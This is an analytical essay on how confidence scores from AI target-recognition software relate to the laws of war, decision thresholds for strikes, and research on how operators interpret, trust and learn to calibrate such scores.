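Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether such an object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. A score of 0.98 for "building" does not reduce that doubt, because it doesn't measure how the building is being used.

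Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't one. What is feasible depends on the time and means available. A crew under fire may have seconds and one camera, while planners who put a fixed building on a target list may have months and a satellite archive. Just Security therefore finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with "everything feasible", since ordinary satellite images showed a playground.

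Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard its definition of a military objective and its duty of verification as customary law, which binds every state. The United States interprets the law as permitting an attack if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. Under that reading a mistaken attack can be lawful, but whoever judges whether the belief was reasonable will ask what the attacker could have checked. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the failure to update the Minab data "went beyond mere negligence" and amounted to a war crime, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Just Security had earlier considered a war crime unlikely on the facts then known, because nobody in the chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. The White House dismissed the UN body, and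 the Pentagon declined to comment on its report.

### Whether certainty can be a number

None of these articles gives a percentage. Whether armies should supply one is disputed, and the question is more pressing because confidence scores make a percentage readily available.

The case for a number starts from the fact that everyone who approves strikes accepts some rate of error, whether or not they state it. "Reasonably certain" may mean 70 percent to one officer and 95 percent to another, without either knowing that they disagree. A stated figure gives a unit one standard and lets investigators check later whether the strikes approved at "95 percent" were right 95 percent of the time.

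Opponents can point out that the same score may be enough in one situation and far too low in another. If a vehicle is racing towards a checkpoint, a score of 0.9 may be the best evidence available before it arrives. If the target is a building that will still be there next week, an attacker who has a score of 0.99 but skips an easy check has not done everything feasible. On the target itself, Just Security says more bluntly that a wrong classification fails the test "regardless of the confidence with which it was held".

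Another objection is that a probability threshold can permit an attack on a person without any evidence specific to him. Suppose solid intelligence shows that 95 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters, but not which ones. Each man then has a 95 percent chance of being a fighter, so a rule that permits attack at 95 percent would permit an attack on any of them, including the five civilians. Philosophers of law have long argued over whether such statistics alone can justify a verdict against one person. Jatho and Kroll raise a version of the problem when they ask whether a system that is better in aggregate is also better in the operator's specific situation.

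This second objection is weaker than it looks, because evidence about an individual also rests on general rates. An analyst trusts a source because that source, or others like him, have usually been right. The point about feasibility is harder to answer. A probability summarises the evidence somebody already has, but whether an attack is lawful also depends on what further evidence they could have obtained. Rules can therefore forbid attacks below a certain probability, but reaching that probability can't by itself make an attack lawful.

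### Deriving a threshold from the cost of errors

Where would such a floor come from? Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers an answer. Let p be the chance that the object is a lawful target. Attacking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false attack). Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C(miss). Attacking has the lower expected cost when

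(1 − p) × C(false attack) < p × C(miss)

and rearranging gives

p > C(false attack) / (C(false attack) + C(miss))

If a false attack is 50 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 50/51, or 0.98. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.50.

The formula applies to any yes-or-no decision, and different decisions about the same image need very different thresholds. The cost ratios below are invented.

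| Decision | Cost of a wrong yes : cost of a wrong no | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Show a possible launcher to an analyst | 1 : 20 | 0.05 |
| Warn that a person may be present | 1 : 50 | 0.02 |
| Attack | 50 : 1 | 0.98 |

The threshold for showing boxes (the first row) determines which detections the analyst spends time on. An operator who sees a box cannot assume that it has passed any test for attack (the last row).

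The formula so far covers only two choices, but the operator can usually also look again. Suppose a second look always gives the right answer, and count a miss as a loss of 1, a false attack as a loss of 50, and a second look as a loss of 0.1, mostly from delay. Attacking at once is then better than looking again only if 50 × (1 − p) is less than 0.1, which means p must exceed 0.998. When p is between 0.1 and 0.998, the best choice is to look again. The option of a check with a small loss therefore raises the threshold for immediate attack, and in this case at least, the result is consistent with the duty to verify.

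The formula requires p, but the operator has only a score, and following the formula is dangerous if the score is overconfident. Take 100 objects scored 0.98. If 98 of them are lawful targets, as the scores imply, attacking them all produces two false attacks, with a total penalty of 100, and holding fire produces 98 misses, with a total penalty of 98. The choice is nearly even, as it should be at the threshold. If only 80 are lawful targets, the penalty is 1,000 for attacking and 80 for holding fire, so following a rule meant to minimise the penalty results in one more than 12 times as large.

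A low base rate can also make a calibrated score misleading. To support a score of 0.98, testers would have to see about 149 outputs in a row with no errors, under conditions like those in the field, to be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below 2 percent. Even then, they would have established only the chance that the label is right. The truck in the earlier example had a calibrated score of 0.98 but a 53 percent chance of being a lawful target, far below the threshold.

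Another objection to the formula is that the law does not trade these errors against each other. The formula sets no minimum threshold. If a commander decides that letting a launcher escape is 50 times as bad as a false attack, the threshold falls to 0.02, and the formula would favor attacking objects that are almost certainly civilian. Articles 50 and 52 do not allow that, because their presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt does not weaken as the target becomes more valuable. The rule on proportionality does weigh military advantage against civilian harm, but it covers only incidental harm from an attack on a military objective and cannot turn a civilian object into a military one.

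Defenders of the formula can reply that "doubt" has to mean more than the faintest possibility, or no army could ever fire, and that people judging what is reasonable probably do consider the stakes. Both points seem right. They support using the formula to show that a proposed threshold is too low, which it can do even with rough estimates of the stakes, but not to show that a particular attack is allowed.

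### Who sets the threshold

Several people can change a threshold, and they may not know about one another. The developer sets a default, an administrator may change it when installing the system, and in some products the person watching the video can adjust it with a slider. According to Abraham, the army set Lavender's threshold and changed it during the war. It is not publicly known who sets any such threshold in Maven.

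A default threshold meant for ordinary object detection was not chosen with war in mind. The commander who will answer for the errors should choose the threshold, advised by a lawyer and by testers who can report the misses and false alarms at each setting. Just Security says that under US doctrine, targeting officers, lawyers and the commander share the duty to verify targets. The threshold should get the same scrutiny as the targets, because it determines which objects reach these people and nobody reviews the ones it removes.

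Operators need to know the threshold even if they can't change it. Suppose the software shows 30 boxes an hour at a threshold of 0.30, and somebody raises the threshold to 0.80 between shifts. The next operator, not told of the change, sees five boxes an hour and might conclude that the enemy has left. The operator also won't know that the remaining boxes are more likely to be right than the old ones, or that the empty parts of the screen are more likely to contain something the software isn't showing.

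### The missing box

The parts of the screen without boxes matter most for civilians, because the system may have missed people there. Before an attack, someone has to estimate who is near the target, and they may mistake the absence of a "person" box for a finding that nobody is there.

An empty screen is good evidence that no one is there only if the software could have detected anyone who was. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that civilians are in a compound, and the software detects people in the open 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If any civilians there would be outdoors, an empty screen cuts the chance that they are present from 30 to 4 percent. If they are equally likely to be all indoors or all outdoors, the chance falls only to 19 percent. If they would all be indoors, it stays at 30 percent, because the camera can't see through a roof.

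The software can also miss people for other reasons. A model trained only on vehicles has no label for a person, so it will never draw a box around one. A threshold that suits launchers will hide most of the low-scoring detections that should prompt a second look, so the warning in the table above uses a threshold of 0.02. A count of boxes is also likely to be lower than the number of people present. If the software finds each person 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will find all ten people in a group only about 11 percent of the time.

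Armies have wrongly taken a lack of detections to mean that their own soldiers were safe. On 1 March 2026, soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait heard an all-clear and took off their protective gear. About 20 minutes later, an Iranian drone hit their command post and killed six of them. An Army review, described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), found that radar had not detected the drone. Radar is a different technology from image recognition, but with either one, a lack of detections is reassuring only if the sensor would have picked up the danger.

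An operator who reports "no civilians detected" should also state where the camera could see, for how long and at what time of day, and what threshold the software was using. Evidence about the inside of a building has to come from other sources, such as records of what the building is for or hours of watching who goes in and out. The missiles reached Minab during morning lessons. Just Security writes that after the first one hit, the principal moved pupils into an interior prayer room, and the second hit that room. Software using overhead imagery could not have detected any child inside it.

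## How people read and follow confidence scores

Real people are less consistent than the operator in the examples so far, who reads 0.95 as a 95 percent chance and acts on it. Someone may believe that a box scored 0.95 is more likely to be right than one scored 0.60, yet accept both. Someone else may reject the box scored 0.60 and still make as many mistakes as before. Experiments therefore have to measure separately what people think a score means, whether it changes what they do, and whether their decisions improve. Studies that seem to contradict each other have often measured different things.

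People can err by following the software when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely automation bias and the tendency to under-rely algorithm aversion.

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, online workers, doctors, or pilots in simulators. None of them was choosing real targets.

### What people think a score means

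Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied three things a user might know about a model: the accuracy its makers state, the accuracy the user observes, and the confidence score on each prediction. They measured trust in four ways, and the table shows how much of the variation in each measure the confidence score and the stated accuracy accounted for.

| Measure of trust | Confidence score | Stated accuracy |
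|---|---|---|
| Belief that the prediction was right | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| Agreement with the model | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Trust that people reported | 0.0% | 3.5% |

Only the first figure in the score column is statistically significant. Participants understood that a higher score meant a prediction was more likely to be right, but this had little measurable effect on whether they followed the prediction.

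Later papers cite this study for nearly opposite conclusions, each of which fits part of the table. Nizri and colleagues write that confidence had minimal impact on trust, while Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, write that it influenced trust significantly.

Even a reader who knows that higher is better may not take the number at face value. According to prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioural economics, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A standard formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability p is

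w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, a value that other researchers had fitted to American survey answers. With that value, a stated 0.90 counts for about 0.79 and a stated 0.10 for about 0.17. A screen would have to show about 0.97 for people to treat it as 0.90. The curve is an average, and nobody has fitted it to officers reading target scores, so a trainer can't use it to predict how far a particular operator will discount a 0.90.

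People also judge how confident a model is from the way its answers are written. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be right and compared their judgements with the model's internal probabilities. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. An operator who reads a fluent paragraph about a possible launcher may therefore feel more certain than the detector's score warrants.

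### Whether people notice that scores are wrong

Most people do not notice moderate miscalibration. In one experiment, Nizri and colleagues showed 150 online workers forecasts from the rain network described earlier. Each worker saw 20 forecasts, said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. Thirty workers saw the network's original, mildly miscalibrated probabilities, and another thirty saw the recalibrated ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the forecasts. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 175 other people judged loan applications.

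Twenty cases are too few to reveal such a mild fault. Similarly, a unit that checks 20 objects in new terrain can be sure of catching only large faults. An operator who rarely finds out what the objects were has even less evidence.

Participants did react when the forecasts had nothing to do with the weather. In another version of the experiment, the researchers showed realistic probabilities but decided at random whether it had rained. People trusted these forecasts least and followed them less closely in their decisions.

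Jingshu Li's group at the National University of Singapore tested larger errors in confidence scores in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024). Participants had trouble detecting scores that were too high or too low, and they made worse decisions because of them. When the researchers told people about the miscalibration, they detected it more easily but then rejected too much correct advice, so their decisions did not improve. Warning people that the scores are wrong apparently helps little unless the warning also explains how to read them.

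### Whether scores change what people do

The rain and loan experiments also measured the correlation between each person's decisions and the probabilities on the screen. Recalibration barely changed this correlation. It rose when the researchers also stretched the calibrated numbers to offset the prospect-theory curve, so high probabilities looked even higher.

This is weaker evidence against calibration than it first appears, because isotonic regression, the method the researchers used, changes the numbers but never reverses their order. Someone who cancels on the days with the highest chance of rain will behave much the same before and after calibration. A correlation also shows only that people followed the forecast, not that they made good decisions. The rain task had no right answer, since one person may sensibly cancel at 30 percent and another at 70.

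Low scores seem to have more effect than high ones. Rezaeian and colleagues asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They saw ten images in each of five conditions. First they worked alone, then saw the software's diagnosis, then its probabilities, and finally two kinds of markings on the image. The software was right 81 percent of the time.

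Scores below 90 percent made the clinicians slower and less willing to agree with a diagnosis than when they saw no score, and lowered their trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Scores of 90 percent or more raised trust by 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant, although the abstract reports a substantial increase. The clinicians always saw diagnoses without scores first, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the difference. The software probably also gave low scores to images that were harder for people to diagnose.

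Confidence scores had almost no visible influence on experts who had other evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in 24 competitive matches. For each of 1,440 question parts, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. One researcher watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers.

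| Reason for the revised answer | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| The AI systems agreed | 54.8% |
| The team's own knowledge | 35.0% |
| An AI system's explanation | 4.4% |
| A confidence score | 2.2% |
| An AI system's reputation | 2.0% |

Answers that teams chose because of a confidence score were right 52.3 percent of the time. That figure must come from about 30 decisions at most, and players may have taken in a score without mentioning it. The teams had good reason to ignore the scores, because different people had built the 16 AI systems and one system's 93 percent did not mean the same as another's. On one question, a system with a score of 93 percent answered carbon, while another with 87 percent correctly answered nitrogen. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen.

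A visible score also does not cancel out a person's general opinion of the software. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 invented patients using advice from a simulated assistant whose scores were calibrated. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant.

When the assistant was wrong and disagreed with a doctor's first diagnosis, doctors with high trust in it switched to its diagnosis 26 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected correct advice 68 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when trust was higher. The researchers did not assign levels of trust at random, so other differences between the doctors may explain some of these gaps. Every doctor had a sound confidence score for every case, but many still followed wrong advice or rejected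 correct advice.

One glaring error can also lead people to reject a system regardless of its confidence scores. In a trivia match, an AI system interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence, when the answer was Christ. Its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

### How scores affect the reader's own certainty

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people's confidence in their own judgments moves toward the software's. They asked 270 Americans to guess from details such as age, occupation and education whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone made 40 guesses alone, 40 with an AI model, and 40 alone again, each time stating how sure they were. The model was right on 80 percent of its 40 cases, and its average confidence score was 80.4 percent.

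During the second stage, people's average certainty moved closer to the model's, whether they used the model as an adviser, competed with it to give the more confident answer, or only watched it decide. Some people became surer and others less sure, so the effect was not just a general rise in certainty. Their accuracy stayed at about 64 percent throughout.

Most participants were already more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the model, so moving towards its 80 percent made them more overconfident. Before they saw the model, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link was no longer detectable in the later stages.

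People who were not told whether their guesses were right stayed closer to the model's confidence after the model was removed. Among those who were told, certainty in the last stage was not significantly closer to the model's than at the start. No group worked through all 120 cases without the model, so practice may account for some of the shift, but the difference between the feedback groups is harder to explain by practice.

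An operator's certainty is a weaker check on the software if the software's scores have influenced it. When an analyst who has worked for weeks beside a detector that usually shows 0.95 says "I'm 95 percent sure," that figure may partly reflect the scores they are used to seeing. In Li and colleagues' study, participants' average confidence in their final answers, given after taking the model's advice, was within 3 percentage points of the model's, compared with 8 points for their first answers. A commander who gets a high score from the software and equal certainty from the analyst should not count them as two independent findings.

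People who pick up certainty from the software's confidence scores do not always follow the software more. When it acted as an adviser, people whose confidence in themselves was badly calibrated rejected its correct answers more often and accepted its wrong ones less often. They seem to have become too sure of their own judgement. The same scores can therefore lead people to rely on the software too much or too little, depending on whether they attach the extra certainty to its answer or to their own.

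### Whether decisions improve

One of the oldest experiments found the clearest benefit from showing people a system's confidence. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots using a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw its continually updated confidence and a trend line of how that confidence had changed.

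Pilots who saw the aid's confidence score change over time had fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The score gave them a reason to reconsider while they still had time to try something else.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an earlier icing experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with one of two kinds of aid or none. Correct advice improved their handling of the ice, but wrong advice made them do worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was particularly large when the aid displayed instructions instead of the aircraft's condition. By the same logic, a wrong "strike this" may do more harm than a wrong "possible launcher".

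Research for the US Air Force also supports scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, gave 130 online workers 18 seconds to correct the labels on a grid of 15 animal photographs. A green border meant the model's confidence was at least 80 percent, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Every grid contained five wrong labels, all with yellow borders.

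People corrected 85 to 91 percent of the model's errors, depending on the kind of error. They did slightly worse, but worked faster, on errors involving animals the model had no label for, such as squirrels. Harris and colleagues suggest that people understood these errors more easily and then grew careless, but add that the difference was small and may be due to chance.

Some participants also checked the green pictures because they did not trust a model that made any mistakes. The extra checks wasted time in this experiment, where green was always right, but they would be wise with a target detector, whose high scores can be wrong.

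Everyone in this experiment worked with borders, so it can't show how much the borders helped. But Harris and colleagues also describe earlier work by the same researchers, some of it unpublished at the time. In that work, people corrected labels better and faster with calibrated models than with models that gave high confidence to everything. They performed worst with models that gave high confidence and were often wrong.

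*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) used the same kind of income-guessing task as Li and colleagues but reached a more modest conclusion. According to Nizri and colleagues' summary, scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability but did not by themselves improve the joint decisions. Better decisions also depended on whether the person had enough knowledge the model lacked to correct its mistakes.

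The claim that high scores make doctors less accurate may be true, but the breast-cancer study sometimes cited for it is poor evidence. Its results table lists a drop of 1.5 percentage points with high scores as statistically significant and a drop of 8.7 points with low scores as not significant. Judging by the table's other figures, the two sets of cases were similar in size, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

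### Why the results conflict

In many of these tasks, a score could hardly have changed the best decision. Suppose someone has to choose between two labels, both kinds of error are equally bad, and they know nothing that the model doesn't. A calibrated model's chosen label is always at least 50 percent likely to be right. The person should therefore accept it whether the score is 0.55 or 0.95, so understanding the score well doesn't change the best choice.

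A confidence score becomes useful when the person reading it has other actions available. The pilots could try a different response to the ice, and the people correcting animal labels could decide which pictures to look at first. Someone approving a strike can usually look again, and a mistaken attack may be far worse than a delay. Experiments that force a choice between two answers, where either mistake is equally bad, therefore underestimate how useful a score could be to an operator.

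The reader's own knowledge also limits how much a score can help. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person is right in 65, including only 5 of the model's 20 errors. Even if the person always knew whether to use the model's answer or their own, they would be right in only 85 cases. If they instead use their own answer whenever the model's score is below 0.70, they may lose more correct answers than they gain. A person can use scores to find doubtful answers, but needs different evidence or better judgement to correct them.

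| Study | Readers | What readers had besides the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | 30 pilots | The aircraft's response, and time to change course | Fewer stalls |
| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | People guessing incomes | Little that the model lacked | Trust improved, decisions did not |
| Nizri and colleagues | 150 online workers, rain task | No other information about the day | Recalibration changed little |
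| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 clinicians | Their own reading of the image | Low scores made them more cautious |
| Gor and colleagues | 23 trivia players | Expert knowledge and a second AI system | Players rarely cited scores |

The trivia players' final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time, up from 42.8 percent for their first answers. Always picking the better of the two AI systems on each question would have given 77.6 percent. So a team can gain a lot from software while hardly using its confidence scores. The players relied instead on whether the systems agreed, which was often a good guide but sometimes misled them. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5 percent of the time.

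Skilled people do not always use advice well. Among the trivia teams, one of the strongest relied too little on the AI systems and one of the weakest relied on them too much, while teams of middling skill struck the best balance. Experts have more grounds for overruling the software, but they are also more willing to overrule it when they are wrong.

Studies also differ in what counts as a bad score. Nizri and colleagues compared a mildly miscalibrated model with a nearly perfect one. The Air Force researchers compared models that flagged their errors with models that did not. Replacing a display that shows 0.95 for every case with one that flags the doubtful cases should help far more than correcting a score from 0.90 to 0.82.

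The effect of stakes is largely unknown. None of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping everything else the same. In the loan experiment a confident mistake cost 10 cents, and in the animal task each wrong label cost 25 cents. One participant in the animal task wrote that the model was suitable for a "relatively insignificant task but not for something very important". Higher stakes may make people check more carefully, but they often come with time pressure, which makes checking harder.

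### Deliberately inflated scores

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argue in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that a calibrated score is not always the best one to show. In their experiments, presenting the AI as more confident than its accuracy justified made people's final answers more accurate on several tasks, because people often give good advice too little weight and an exaggerated score compensates for this.

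An exaggerated confidence score can help people who follow a model too rarely. Suppose a person and a model disagree in 100 cases with two possible labels, and the model is right in 70. If the person follows the model in 50 cases chosen at random, they will be right in 50 of the 100. If a higher displayed score persuades them to follow it in 80, also chosen at random, they will be right in 62. They would do best to follow it every time and be right in 70.

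The same exaggeration does equal harm if the model fails in a new place. Suppose the model is right in 30 of 100 disagreements. Someone who follows it in half of them is right in 50, while someone who follows it in 80 percent is right in 38. The designer has adjusted the score for a particular model, task and group of people, and a change in any of them can mean that the adjustment makes people less accurate instead of more.

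A stronger objection for weapons is that an inflated score is no longer a probability, so nobody can use it in a calculation that requires one. If the screen shows 0.97 instead of a calibrated 0.90 to offset the prospect-theory curve, an officer who corrects for rare targets will get the wrong answer. In the earlier case, where half the test objects were launchers but only one in 100 objects in the field is, correcting a score of 0.90 gives an 8 percent chance that the object is a launcher. Correcting 0.97 gives 25 percent.

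Operators may also learn that the software exaggerates its scores and start discounting them again, perhaps by too much. In a decision to attack, making people more willing to accept a label also makes them more willing to accept a false one. Vodrahalli and colleagues' result does show that people may follow good advice too rarely when scores aren't exaggerated, but that is a poor reason to show a false score to someone approving a strike.

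### What carries over to weapons

An Army-supported experiment used the task closest to target recognition, but it did not include confidence scores. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to find tanks in simulated grassland. An aid marked possible tanks with icons, and its reliability varied from 25 to 100 percent. In half the conditions its only errors were misses, where it left real tanks unmarked, and in the other half its only errors were false alarms, where it marked houses as tanks.

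The aid's misses did little harm, because people searched longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. But even a modest number of false alarms made people overlook more tanks than they did with no aid, although the aid had marked every tank. They also clicked on more houses, spent less time on each scene, and did worst with distant targets. Overall, people with the false-alarm aid were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those whose aid left some tanks unmarked.

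Yet the two groups reported similar levels of trust. Monfort and colleagues conclude that people were partly unaware of how the false alarms affected them. This is plausible but unproven, because each person saw only one kind of error and had nothing to compare it with. The false-alarm scenes also contained fewer real tanks, and people tend to miss rare targets more often. The finding is still a reason not to judge a detector by whether its users say they trust it.

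A commander worried about missing launchers may lower the confidence threshold. But if the extra boxes the software then draws are mostly false alarms, the operator may search less carefully and miss launchers that the software has marked. Soldiers would be more motivated than students, but they may tire in the same way over a long shift.

The artillery targeter described by the journalist Katrina Manson, who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", may have gone through something similar. This is a secondhand account of one person, and GZERO Media's summary of it doesn't mention confidence scores or how many of the targets were wrong. Accepting nearly everything would be reasonable if the software were nearly always right and somebody else checked each target. The account shows that a user's scepticism can fade in real targeting work, but not that scores caused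 this or that it led to mistakes.

Pilots have also tried live probabilities for air combat. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a virtual-reality cockpit for an aircraft that flies itself in a dogfight. One display gave the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, such as 75 percent. The developers found this estimate hard to calculate and concluded that it had to be reliable to be useful. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so they had to slow the display for people to follow it. These were early findings from a prototype, with no measure of whether pilots made better decisions.

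The exact effects in these studies probably won't carry over to weapons, because the people, stakes and software differ too much, but some of the mechanisms probably will. A moderately inflated score is hard to notice mainly because people see too few cases, and this is as true of soldiers as of students. The confidence people absorbed lasted longest when they got no feedback, and operators often get none because sometimes nobody inspects the target after a strike.

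The experiments may underestimate over-reliance because Li and colleagues, Gor and colleagues, and Srinivasan and Thomason all asked people for their own answer before showing them the model's. Each person therefore had an independent judgement to defend. Operators whose targeting screen already shows a box and a label around the vehicle may never form a judgement of their own.

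## Whether people can learn how far to rely on a score

Most participants in those experiments got only a short introduction. An army can prepare its operators better, either by letting them practise on cases and telling them the right answers, or by teaching them how scores behave and where the software fails. People learn a lot from practice, at least under easy conditions. The results of teaching are more mixed, and no published trial seems to have taught people to read a target detector's scores and then measured whether their decisions about targets improved.

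### Fifty trials with the answer shown

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 online participants to each judge 50 times whether an AI was right. On each trial, coloured dots moved on the screen for one second. The AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave a confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10 percent. Participants answered "correct" or "wrong", learned immediately whether their answer was right, and earned a cent if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful information was the score, and participants had to work out for themselves what it meant.

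Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of scoring. The AI was right half the time for every participant. The typical scores below are medians, calculated from the distributions Li and Steyvers published.

| Kind of scoring | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.27 | 62% | 86% |
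| Overconfident | 0.88 | 0.50 | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 0.50 | 0.12 | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 0.27 | 0.73 | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants at first accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19 percent of the wrong answers and 92 percent of the right ones. This took about nine minutes, and nobody had warned them that the scores ran high.

With reversed scoring, a high score meant that the AI was probably wrong. Participants began below chance because they trusted high scores. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who was right in no more than 60 percent of the last 20 trials as a non-learner. Non-learners made up 44 percent of the people with reversed scoring and less than 15 percent of those with each of the other kinds. People can apparently correct for a score that is too high or too low much more easily than for one that is reversed.

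### A model of what they learned

To explain these results, Li and Steyvers assumed that each person carries two numbers in mind. One is a baseline of trust, b, which says how much the person trusts the AI whatever its score. The other is a sensitivity, w, which says how much difference the score makes. If the AI's score is c, the person believes that the chance v of its being right satisfies

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

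Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 treats every score as the actual probability. Someone with w = 0 ignores scores, and someone with a negative w trusts low scores more than high ones. Participants started with an average b of about 0.60 and w of about 0.69. A person with those values would treat a score of 0.5 as a 65 percent chance and a score of 0.9 as an 89 percent chance.

After each trial, the person compares this belief, v, with what happened. The error is 1 − v if the AI was right and 0 − v if it was wrong. The baseline then changes by the error multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate. The sensitivity changes by a fraction of the error multiplied by log(c / (1 − c)), so it changes most after very high or very low scores.

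Suppose the AI gives a score of 0.9 and is wrong, and both learning rates are 0.2. The error is −0.89. The baseline falls from 0.60 to 0.42 and the sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.30. A score of 0.9 then feels like a 75 percent chance instead of 89 percent, and a score of 0.5 feels like 60 percent instead of 65.

In the overconfident condition, the average baseline fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, while the sensitivity rose to nearly 3. Participants became more suspicious of the AI in general and more attentive to its scores. Their baseline also moved faster after the AI's mistakes (a learning rate of 0.46) than after its successes (0.29).

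The people who learned the reversed scoring ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, while the non-learners ended at 0.01. The non-learners had noticed that high scores should not be trusted, but they never learned to trust low ones. An operator who responded this way would look like someone who had stopped reading the score.

The model correctly predicted 75 percent of individual decisions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is a decent fit, but other learning rules might fit as well, so the formula is better treated as a way to think about practice than as an established fact about how the mind works.

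### Why an operator's task is harder

The scores in this experiment were far more informative than a detector's are likely to be. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97 percent of the time. For the overconfident AI, the published distributions imply the following shares of right answers:

| Score shown | Share right |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 95% |
| 0.9 | Almost 100% |

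The AI was overconfident on average, but anyone who accepted its answers from 0.8 upwards and rejected the rest would hardly ever go wrong. Participants therefore needed to learn only one cut-off. With an overconfident detector, operators usually have to learn how often a given score is right, for example that labels scored 0.95 are right 80 percent of the time. A cut-off may not help them, because the detector may give 0.95 to right and wrong labels alike.

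Fifty cases can be enough to tell sound scores from inflated ones, if somebody counts the errors. Of 50 objects scored 0.95, two or three should be mislabelled if the scores are sound, and about ten if only 80 percent of the labels are right. Seven or more errors would occur about 1 percent of the time with sound scores and about 90 percent of the time with the inflated ones. People may not notice the difference without a tally. The online workers who saw 20 rain forecasts did not notice a milder fault, so a written log is probably safer than an operator's memory.

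Li and Steyvers point out other limits. Participants did a single session, so nobody knows how much they remembered a week later. They could not check the AI's answer against the picture, as an analyst can. The pattern never changed and the right answer appeared immediately after every trial, the two conditions least likely to hold in a war.

### When the outcome comes late or never

An operator may approve a strike and learn what was in the vehicle only weeks later, or never. If investigators establish the facts in one case out of ten, an operator needs 500 cases to get as much feedback as these participants got from 50. By then, the weather, the enemy's habits and the software may all have changed.

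The cases on which operators get feedback are also a biased sample. Suppose a system labels 100 objects as launchers and is right about 70 of them. The operator accepts 60 labels, of which 50 are correct, and rejects 40, of which 20 are correct. If he gets feedback only on the labels he accepted, he learns about the 10 wrong labels he accepted but not the 20 correct ones he rejected. Every mistake he learns about gives him a reason to accept fewer labels, even though he already wrongly rejects twice as many as he wrongly accepts.

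If a unit records every object it destroys as a confirmed target, its strike reports will show the operator that the software was right every time. In Li and Steyvers' model, each such report raises the baseline, and also raises the sensitivity if the score was above 0.5. The same learning process that protected participants from an overconfident AI would then increase an operator's trust in one.

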